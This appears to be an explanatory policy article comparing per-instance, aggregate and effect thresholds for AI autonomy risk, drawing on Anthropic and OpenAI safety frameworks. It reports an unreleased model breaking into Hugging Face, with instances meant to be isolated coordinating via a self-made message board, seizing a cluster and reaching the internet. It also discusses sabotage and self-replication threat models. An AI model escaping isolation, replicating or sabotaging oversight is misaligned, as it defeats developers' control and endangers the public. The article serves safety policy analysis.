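# AI autonomy risk thresholds: judging one model instance or counting total deployed throughput

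## What an autonomy risk threshold counts

An autonomy risk threshold is a stated level at which a developer or government calls for stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny of an AI system. The level may refer to how independently the system acts, how much that independent action is used, or what effects it has. Most of these thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers publish which capabilities or uses call for which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first such framework in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

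A threshold has three parts: a condition, a way to check it, and a consequence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between them as "if-then". If a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, the developer's safeguards must reach a matching level, and a developer that cannot do this should pause. The check is usually an evaluation, a set of test tasks run on the model by the developer or an outside party. The consequence may be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limits on who may use it, or a halt. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting deployment in nine. The conditions are often vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% when Stelling and colleagues graded how well they had defined the risk they would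 accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

Two bodies of law now build on the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Both start from a model's capabilities, although the Code also allows other metrics. But a model does nothing until someone runs it, and a threshold may or may not account for how many copies a company runs, how fast, and with how much computation.

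Autonomy worries developers for three main reasons. First, an AI system with wide access inside an AI company could sabotage the company's work, for instance by tampering with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for this danger. Second, a system could replicate itself across servers and earn the money to keep running. Third, AI systems could take over AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and advance it faster than people can oversee it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, expect that newer models might then be harder to understand and that defences against misuse might fall behind the threats these models create.

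These dangers need different numbers of running copies. One well-placed copy might be enough for sabotage, while replacing a research department takes a great many at once. Self-replication starts with one copy and becomes a disaster as the copies multiply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 risk analysis, therefore sets two thresholds for it. The "yellow" warning zone is based on how AI agents behave in tests, and the "red" line is reserved for unauthorised replication that causes widespread disruption to digital infrastructure.

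### One request, followed through

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes what happens when a user asks an AI agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. A program waits in a loop for messages. When the request arrives, the program combines it with the chat history, the user's preferences, any long-term memory and a description of the available tools into one text for the model. The model's output may call for a tool, such as a weather service. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this exchange continues until the spreadsheet is filled in and the user has an answer.

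The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the means to start further sessions. The model's context is the text it has to work with at a given moment. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model, with its own task and context. If a thousand employees of a company each send a request to the same model at the same moment, a thousand instances run side by side. An organisation's fleet is all the instances it runs at the same time.

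Language models process text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so the request, the weather data and the finished table can all be measured in tokens. The other common measure is computation, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total computation used to make the model, and the developer had used all of it before the user typed anything. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and it grows with every request. Throughput is the amount of AI work done per unit of time. Spreadsheets per hour would be an adequate measure for this one task, but a fleet does many kinds of work, so people usually approximate throughput by tokens or computation.

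### Three families of threshold

A per-instance threshold depends on what one instance can do. For the forecast task, an evaluator would give the request to a single instance and record whether it fills in the spreadsheet without help. The number of deployed instances does not affect the result.

An aggregate threshold depends on a total across all deployed instances, such as the number of copies, the tokens they process, the inference compute they use or how much people use them. For example, it could count how many spreadsheets all of a company's instances fill in a day, and an evaluator might not need to look closely at any single instance.

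An effect threshold depends on a result in the world, however many instances produced it. The evaluator ignores the spreadsheets and checks whether the company now plans better for bad weather. In AI R&D, the result is faster AI progress, and the unit is the organisation's output over some period. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding describes the organisation's pace and would hold whether ten instances or ten million had contributed.

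The verdict on the same model can depend on which family of threshold is used. Anterola and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks, where OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the additional harm expected from it, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Some frameworks combine families. Anthropic lists "capability or usage" thresholds in one table, and its AI R&D threshold includes one test of whether models could replace its research staff and another of the pace of progress.

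The numerical triggers in law belong to none of the three. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the legal regimes that have compute thresholds and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but it stays the same however many instances the developer later runs.

### Two laboratories

Suppose laboratory X has a stronger model than laboratory Y. One instance of X's model can carry a research project from an idea to a tested result, but the model is expensive to run and X runs few copies. Instances of Y's model can manage only well-defined pieces of such a project, but the model is cheap to run and Y runs very many copies day and night.

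A per-instance threshold ranks X above Y, and enlarging Y's fleet would not bring Y any closer to the threshold. A threshold on copies or tokens ranks Y first, and X could switch to a far stronger model without changing its count. The ranking under an aggregate threshold also depends on which total the rule uses. A large model generally needs more computation per token, so X might use more inference compute even though Y runs more copies.

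The effect on AI progress does not follow from the description. X will speed up more if progress is held up by a few hard problems that only the stronger model can solve, while Y will speed up more if the obstacle is a large amount of routine coding and checking, though perhaps by less than the size of its fleet suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that parallel instances do not necessarily produce independent work and may coordinate unreliably, and concludes that counting copies is an inadequate measure of capability. It is also possible that neither laboratory speeds up, because both lack the chips to run more experiments. Both would then fall below an effect threshold on the pace of progress, even if X's model were capable of sabotage.

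*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) describes a similar case within a single company. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published the system card (the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met its threshold for automated AI R&D. The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its share offering that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go.

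Evidence is harder for outsiders to check when a threshold covers a whole company rather than one model. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators studied the company as a whole and had access to non-public information. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but they have no similar way to repeat a study of a company's internal progress.

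### Where one instance ends

Comparing X and Y assumes that an evaluator can tell where one instance stops. This is easy for a single forecast, but harder when a user asks for forecasts for every capital city in the world. If the scaffold permits it, the first instance can start a sub-agent for each city (a further instance with its own context) and combine the results. The user sends one request and receives one spreadsheet, so this looks like the work of one agent, but the logs record many instances.

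Agents ordinarily delegate in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "delegating tasks to other agents" as an example in its definition of an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as a compound software system containing one or more models, and the agent's user may be a human or another AI. By either definition, one agent can contain many instances.

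*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses an invented case to discuss whether a Claude agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network counts as one agent or seventeen. Its general principle is to count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but it lists several difficulties in applying this: models from different companies may work together on one job, an agent's weights and instructions may change over time, and some instances exist only for the length of a task. Counting by shared purpose makes sense when a court needs to know which agent did the damage. It is less useful for a risk threshold, because seventeen instances with one purpose can still do far more work than one.

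A more mechanical count also has problems. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which proposes identifiers for AI systems and their instances, describes how instances branch and merge. Two instances branch when they share a past context and then continue separately, and they merge when their contexts are combined in a new instance. The paper treats the new instance as separate because users could keep the originals running alongside it. An instance that branches just before the end of a long task thus becomes two, although the two share nearly all of their work.

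The amount of work one instance does can also grow with its test budget, which is the tokens, time or money that evaluators let a system spend on a task. An instance may get only one attempt on a small budget, but on a very large one it can try many approaches, discard most of them and check the rest, all with the same weights. Anterola and colleagues caution that benchmark scores might depend on the scaffold and the inference compute allowed, so a result may be only a lower bound on what the model can do. What one instance can do therefore has no fixed value until someone specifies the scaffold and the inference compute.

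Laboratory Y could place its entire fleet under one coordinating instance and submit it for testing as a single agent. If the evaluator accepts that, Y might overtake laboratory X without any improvement in its model, and the per-instance test in practice becomes a test of the fleet. If the evaluator forbids sub-agents and caps the budget, the test clearly applies to one instance again, but it no longer covers the way Y actually works. A per-instance threshold can therefore give either result unless it specifies in advance whether sub-agents are allowed and how large the budget is.

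### The four disputes

The choice between the families depends on four disputes. The most basic is whether enough copies of Y's model could substitute for one instance of X's, or whether some work is beyond any number of copies.

Measurement is also a problem. A developer can shrink a test budget or move work to instances that nobody counts, and progress has causes other than AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, warns that even with agreed thresholds for loss of control, it would be hard to tell when a system had crossed them, because capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand.

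There is also disagreement over whether triggers based on training compute still fit systems that do much of their computation at inference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has real strengths, including that developers can estimate it before a model exists. But it advises against using a training compute threshold alone, partly because computation is shifting from training to inference.

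The last dispute is over what a regulator could see. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes the deployer, which runs an AI system for users, from the compute provider, which supplies and maintains the hardware and may be an independent company or the developer itself. The deployer can in principle access all user inputs, but may choose not to keep them, to respect users' privacy. To know a fleet's total throughput, a regulator would need records from either the deployer or the compute provider, and a way to check that those records were complete.

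## The case for judging a single instance

The case for per-instance thresholds rests on several claims. Every harmful act by an AI system requires some ability, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended computer network, and at least one instance must have that ability. A developer can test for it before releasing the model. The ability lies in the model's weights, so it remains if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Models are also easy to copy, so once one instance can do something, many soon can. If all of these claims hold, testing one instance gives a warning about all the deployed copies before they are deployed.

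### No act without an able instance

Running more copies of a model does not help with a task that no copy can do. If an instance has no chance of breaking into a well-defended server, a thousand instances that each try once will all fail. The thresholds in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fit this reasoning. They describe abilities that would raise the risk of severe harm, whether the system acts alone or helps a person. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI also lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as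 a whole cyberattack, with no human directing it. OpenAI describes both abilities without specifying how many copies of the model are running.

The case for judging a single instance is hard to dispute for sabotage inside an AI company. An agent that tampers with the training of its successor needs access and skill, and it may have to succeed only once. The case is weaker where the harm comes from volume. OpenAI's lower cybersecurity level, High, covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the danger there is more attacks of a familiar kind. Each attack still needs an instance that can carry it out, but a single attack would rarely be a catastrophe.

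A person can also divide harmful work among sessions that each look innocent. The person supplies the plan, and no instance needs to be able to carry out the whole act. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal.

### What a developer can learn before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure what one instance does but can only guess how many copies people will run. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers before deploying it. For each test, the company sets a score in advance that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a closer study, for instance by outside experts. The testers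 use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it.

In 2026 this process flagged a model before its release. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and after further evaluations it confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. A threshold on customers' use could not have given this warning, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

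That summer, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The breach supports the per-instance view in one respect, since it happened without any public deployment. But a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs security controls during development, but the other safeguards are due only before deployment. Only the Critical level requires all the safeguards during development.

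A developer can prove that a model has crossed a per-instance threshold by showing that one instance completes the task, but it can only argue that a model has not, because a failure may just reflect the scaffold or the budget. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

### What travels with the weights

A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has the file and enough chips can start an instance with the abilities of the original. The developer's monitoring, usage limits and any cap on the number of copies work only on its own servers.

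Laboratory X runs few copies of its strong model, so it might never reach an aggregate threshold. If thieves took the weights, they could run as many copies as their chips allowed, and nobody could count them. A per-instance threshold would have required X to guard the weights beforehand, whatever the size of its fleet. Publishing the weights has the same effect as theft, except that it is deliberate and nobody can undo it. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests a harder test for a model whose weights the company plans to release, in which testers train it further on the dangerous task, since any recipient could do the same.

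The safeguards that developers require at these thresholds fit this argument. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls in every category, and it lists no other safeguard for AI self-improvement, its name for AI R&D by AI. Developers cannot promise that such controls will always hold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now includes stronger protection against theft by states, which the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4, only among its recommendations to the whole industry. RAND considers the next level up impossible at present. A developer that cannot rule out theft has good reason to judge a model by what someone else could do with its weights.

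However, what an instance can do also depends on its scaffold and inference compute, and a thief who copies the weights gets neither. Others can write a scaffold, since it is ordinary software, but chips are harder to get. A small group with stolen weights might run a handful of instances, enough for one serious cyberattack but far too few to replace a research department. The argument from weights is therefore strong for dangers that a few instances can cause, but weaker for automated AI R&D, which would also require a great many chips.

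A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for the GPT-6.2 models. A distilled model has different weights from the original and would need separate testing.

### Replication

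Self-replication seems well suited to a per-instance threshold, because one instance is enough to start it. OpenAI's research category "autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model that can copy itself, keep running when people try to switch it off, obtain the resources it needs to continue and grow, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The category triggers no safeguards yet. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it split its older "model autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. It set thresholds only for self-improvement, because it considered its account of how the other two could cause harm too immature. For replication, the response it has in mind is to move it into a category with thresholds.

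OpenAI's description puts the first copy and the final catastrophe in one category, while the July 2025 risk analysis mentioned earlier separates them with its yellow and red lines.

Setting a threshold for the first stage is harder than it looks. Suppose an evaluator asks agents to copy themselves to another server, using three models that differ only in size. Agents running the smallest model never succeed, those running the middle one succeed in 40% of attempts, and those running the largest always succeed.

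The middle score offers less protection than it seems to, because repeated attempts make at least one success more likely. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 40% success rate has a probability of 1 − 0.6ⁿ of succeeding at least once in n attempts, which is 92% for five attempts and more than 99% for ten. For the smallest model, the probability stays at zero however many agents try, provided that its true success rate is zero, which a run of failures cannot prove. A per-instance threshold for replication should therefore distinguish models that never succeed from those that sometimes do, since models would cross a threshold set at reliable success late.

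A model with a perfect score on a copying test is still far from dangerous, because the test can leave out the hard parts, such as stealing guarded weights, renting servers, earning the money to pay for them and hiding from people who want to switch the copies off. OpenAI's description includes several of these. If the largest model's weights were already public, one more copy would add little to what people could already do, but the model would still cross a threshold based on copying alone. Whether copies survive and multiply depends heavily on defences and resources outside the model, which laboratory success rates don't measure.

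### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

For about a year, Anthropic had a threshold that compared a model with one employee. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective March 31, 2025, split the existing AI R&D threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as quoted by Williams and Freund. The higher one, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed only a footnote about security.

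The wording is more exact than most. "Fully" excludes a model that needs a person to intervene, "remote-only" excludes physical work, and "entry-level" sets the standard of skill. But a researcher's work goes on for months and includes deciding which results to trust and what to try next, so no short set of tasks covers all of it. The wording also leaves open whether one instance has to do the whole job or may hand parts of it to others.

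Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level. It added that, for both this model and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently ruling the level out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement, so it was already doing a good part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

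Tests can more easily rule out the ability to do a researcher's job than confirm it, which probably explains much of this difficulty. A developer can easily clear a model that fails simple research tasks. Once a model passes them, the developer has to show that it still can't do some other part of the job, and the remaining parts are the hardest to test. Per-instance tests therefore gave clear results when models were weak, but the results became unclear as they began to matter.

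Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped both levels in favour of a single threshold on the pace of AI progress. According to Williams and Freund, the company also no longer commits to making an affirmative case. Instead, it recommends that all developers at this threshold give a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Its own regular risk reports may cover some of the same points.

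Anthropic's stated reasons concern capability levels in general, not AI R&D-4 in particular. Anthropic (2026) explained that levels fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of evaluation was too immature to settle whether a model had passed one. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory study did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty also made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and Anthropic thought that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.

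Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a higher level had been crossed, since doing so would have led to costly safeguards or even a pause. They had expected the company to avoid pausing anyway, and they came to prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep.

None of these reasons is an objection to judging a single instance, because an unclear threshold with burdensome consequences causes trouble whatever it applies to. Anthropic's hesitant verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 indicates that its new threshold has not ended the uncertainty either. The history of AI R&D-4 counts against the claim that a developer can settle the question by testing before release, but not against the claims about weights or copying.

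### One assistant for every researcher

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is harder to classify. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The comparison to one assistant suggests a test of a single instance, but the threshold is defined by the impact of giving every researcher such an assistant, which suggests counting many instances together.

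A model can meet either of these two elements without meeting the other. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 researchers and built a model as good as the assistant described, but so expensive that the company could run only 50 instances. The model would match the yardstick, but 950 researchers would have no assistant. Now suppose a cheaper model fell well short of a mid-career engineer, but every researcher ran thirty copies of it on small chores and got as much done as with one good assistant. This model would have the impact, although no instance matched the yardstick.

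OpenAI's ratings suggest that in practice it judges the model. In July 2026 it found that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated only Astra High, the first of its externally released models to reach that level, as Mowshowitz reports. The same researchers had access to both models and the same company owned the chips, so the difference in ratings must come from the models themselves or from how OpenAI expected to use them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations for this level, as it does for biology and cybersecurity. The release date has little to do with the impact, though, because OpenAI's staff were using both models before the public could, and any gain to its researchers would have begun then.

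The Critical level for self-improvement contains a purer per-instance condition. OpenAI regards AI R&D as fully automated if there is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a large and lasting acceleration of AI progress. It calls the agent a leading indicator and the acceleration a lagging one, presumably because the agent would exist before its work sped up progress. This is a good reason to keep a per-instance condition even in a policy mainly concerned with effects. At the Critical level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a warning that arrives after months of acceleration leaves little time for that.

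However, OpenAI does not define "superhuman". An agent might count as superhuman because it has better ideas than any human scientist, or because it does ordinary work a hundred times as fast. The condition also does not limit how many other instances the agent may start. Laboratory Y, with one instance coordinating its entire fleet, could meet the condition without a better model.

The wording may change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and its November system card still used the High and Critical levels. OpenAI had already said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, that it would keep using and developing the older framework, and that the older framework does not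 depend on the compute thresholds in law.

### How many copies does cheap copying provide?

OpenAI wrote "every researcher" into its threshold, stating an assumption that Anthropic had left unspoken in AI R&D-4. One more entry-level researcher would hardly change the pace of AI progress at a large company. A model that can do the job is alarming because the company could run thousands of instances of it. This per-instance threshold therefore works as a warning only if the developer has the chips to run that many instances and chooses to do so.

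Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so the number of instances an organisation can run at once is roughly its available inference compute divided by what each instance needs. If one instance occupies eight chips, a company with 80,000 free chips could run 10,000 instances, while a thief with 80 chips could run ten. A per-instance test gives the same result for both. Prices can also change after a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to the outlet's report that the model launched at lower rates for software developers. A lower price lets customers run more instances for the same money without changing the model's rating.

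Some wrong assumptions about scale are more serious than others. If a developer deploys fewer copies than the threshold assumes, it takes precautions too early and loses some time and money. But a developer that runs a weaker model in enormous numbers may never reach the threshold. Defenders of the per-instance view can accept the early precautions as reasonable. To dismiss the risk from weaker models, they have to show that such models cannot do serious harm however many are running, and the fact that models are cheap to copy is not evidence of that.

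Supporters of judging a single instance can fairly reply that a threshold can depend on one instance while the safeguards it triggers apply to all of them. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and it estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the number of instances doubles, so does the monitoring, and nobody has to set a threshold for the number of instances.

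But monitoring that covers every instance still misses some failures, and their number grows with use. For harassment, a much milder problem, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules. That would be 86 violations in a million turns and 86,000 in a billion, with no change in the model or its rating. Similarly, a failure rate for autonomous action inside a company might be tolerable with ten instances but not with ten million.

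OpenAI's cybersecurity rules take some account of deployment scale. A model's ability determines whether it is rated High, and a High model needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI does not specify how many instances count as large-scale.

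## The case for counting copies, speed and inference compute

A company can run ten copies of a model or a million without changing the weights, and supporters of aggregate thresholds regard these as different risks. Ten copies can write a few programs or attack a few targets at a time, and a small team could read much of what they produce. A million copies can do a hundred thousand times as much, and people could read only a tiny sample. If harm grows with the amount of work, a test of one copy leaves out much of what determines it.

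*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, should rise as developers devote more computation to AI agents, because the more dangerous a plan is, the more computation it requires. Loss of control becomes more likely because the agents get better at hacking and deception, and more severe because they can do more damage afterwards. But most of this argument depends on the agents' ability, which a test of a single instance could also detect. To justify counting copies, speed and inference compute, one must also show that risk grows with scale even when ability stays the same.

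The break-in at Hugging Face gives that claim some support, because many instances took part. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, OpenAI had meant to keep the instances isolated, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared the software flaws they discovered, took control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters and reached the internet. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adds that the agents used a message board they had created inside OpenAI's systems. A test of one isolated instance could not have revealed this cooperation, although one instance might have managed the break-in alone, given enough time.

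### Four things to count

"Scale" can refer to at least four quantities. One is the number of copies running at once, which matters when copies can cooperate or when people have to supervise them. Another is the total tokens or computation used over a period, such as a month. A company that runs a thousand copies for one hour may have the same monthly total as a company that runs ten copies for a hundred hours, but only the first has a thousand agents to supervise at once.

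Speed relative to humans is a separate concern because an agent that does a week's work in an afternoon leaves people less time to notice a mistake and stop it. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 37 words a second, roughly fifteen times as fast as people speak. Much of that text is reasoning or failed attempts, so the agent does not finish work fifteen times as fast.

Reach covers how many people use a system, what it is permitted to do, and how much an organisation relies on it. Reach can be large even when the other quantities are small. A single instance that approves every change to a bank's software processes few tokens, but an error could affect every customer. A million instances translating restaurant menus can do little damage, even though they process far more tokens.

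### From chips to copies

US law requires AI companies to disclose very little about how they divide their computation, as IFP notes, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to produce 2,000 tokens a second by serving many copies at once, and each agent uses 50 tokens a second. The number of copies is then

100,000 × 2,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000,000.

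If the company sets aside 5% of its chips for its own AI research, it can run 200,000 research copies. These can work all 168 hours of the week, matching the hours of 840,000 people working 40-hour weeks, though the copies may spend many of those hours on useless work.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Copies at once | Research copies | Tokens per second, whole fleet |
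|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 200,000 | 200 million |
| 50,000 chips | 2 million | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Larger model, 200 tokens a second per chip | 400,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Faster agents, 500 tokens a second each | 400,000 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| Agents spend half their time waiting for tools | 8 million | 400,000 | 200 million |
| 50% of chips for research | 4 million | 2 million | 200 million |

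The fleet with the larger model and the fleet with faster agents have the same number of copies, but their token totals differ by a factor of ten. The larger model's total falls because each token takes more computation, while the chips' total computation stays the same. Thresholds on copies, tokens and computation could therefore rank these fleets differently. The last row matters most for AI research, because the company gets ten times as many research copies by reassigning chips, without changing the model or the total number of copies or tokens.

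Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. At the speeds assumed here, 250 chips could run that many agents, which is 1/400 of the example fleet.

### When the first human-level models are expensive

Chip numbers matter less if each task needs more computation. The philosopher Toby Ord explores the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model once training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that these chips could run millions of copies. Ord thinks the number matters because it affects how much a new model changes the world on the day it is ready.

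He then imagines that developers improve their systems mainly by spending more inference compute on each task. If a task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. In the example fleet, the 4 million simultaneous tasks would fall to 40,000, and the 200,000 research tasks would fall to 2,000.

Using more inference also changes the price of running a system. If earlier trends had continued, the first human-level systems would have cost much less to run than human workers. Companies could have deployed them at a large profit, used the money to rent more chips and run more copies, and repeated this. But each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of a task by up to ten times, so the first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study them, and political leaders could see them demonstrated,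 before they transformed the economy. A per-instance threshold would give the same result for a cheap system and an equally capable expensive one, although their immediate effects might be very different.

Ord was examining a scenario in which initial training stayed near the scale of GPT-4 or grew only slowly, and he was very uncertain whether it would happen. The arithmetic holds whether or not it does, but a high price may not last. Ord reports that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model was falling by a factor of four each year. If running costs fell at the same rate, a system that cost ten times as much as human workers would match their cost in about 20 months. High prices also give little protection against sabotage, since a few well-placed copies might be enough and a company might willingly pay for those.

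### A population that grows by itself

The number of copies is especially important when a model can replicate itself, because the copies can make more copies. In 2023 Anthropic treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it made the ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first considered did not require those safeguards. That decision leaves open what a large group of such agents could do together.

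Crawley and Tanaka study this with a model borrowed from ecology. In each interval some agents join the population, for instance when existing agents break into a server and start new ones there. Others drop out because defenders shut them down or their money runs out. Suppose each agent works alone. Let q be the probability that its attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents it adds when it does, and μ the fraction of agents lost in the interval. The expected population grows only if

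κq > μ.

This condition does not depend on the number of agents, because doubling that number doubles both additions and losses. So if agents work alone and the strength of the defences is fixed, a per-instance threshold on q is the right one for this danger.

If N agents cooperate on one attempt, their chance of success, p(N), may rise with N. The condition for growth becomes κp(N) > μ, and the population may shrink below some critical size and grow above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect and have found it in animals that survive better in groups.

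In an invented example, a successful attempt adds one agent for every two already present (κ = 0.5), and defenders remove 10% of the agents in each interval (μ = 0.1). The population then grows if attempts succeed more than 20% of the time. Suppose ten agents succeed 5% of the time, and each doubling of their number reduces their failure rate by 7%. The critical size is then about 52, so a group of 40 agents would shrink and a group of 60 would grow, even though the agents in both groups are equally capable.

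Crawley and Tanaka present their model as a toy theory and don't claim that its predictions are precise. It assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of a large population as of a small one, but a large population may be easier to notice. It also assumes that the agents don't run out of servers to take over. If either assumption fails, the critical size could rise, or growth could stop soon after it began. The model does show that assessing one agent alone can miss the danger from a group if cooperation helps enough. The message board at OpenAI is evidence that agents can cooperate in this way.

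### Reliance and replacement in company frameworks

Two companies already include use or collective work in their thresholds. Anthropic's current "capability or usage" wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest version listed on December 2.

The threshold for sabotage depends most clearly on usage. It covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and conceal their actions, such that they could plausibly commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on how a company uses the model. The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps train and test its successors, but not in a shop's customer service department. Because the required ability is only "moderate",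 a fairly ordinary model can meet the threshold if it is heavily relied on.

The case for judging a single instance seemed strongest for sabotage, but even a capable instance cannot do the damage without access. This does not mean a company should count copies, because one copy with broad access may be more dangerous than a million without it. Anthropic also gives no number for "highly relied on", so it has to judge when its own reliance has become high.

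One condition of the threshold for automated AI R&D is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for" everyone on its research and research engineering staff at a competitive price, which the company defines as within a factor of 5. A separate condition concerns the pace of AI progress, and Zinner links Anthropic's November determination to that condition.

The old AI R&D-4 level described one entry-level researcher, while the replacement test covers the whole research staff, and whether models meet it depends on their price. Suppose Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year. Models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the test, but models that needed $20 billion would not. If the price of inference then fell by four-fifths, the more expensive models would meet it too, with no change to their weights. Evaluators therefore need to know what it would cost to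 run enough AI systems to replace the whole research staff, as well as what one instance can do.

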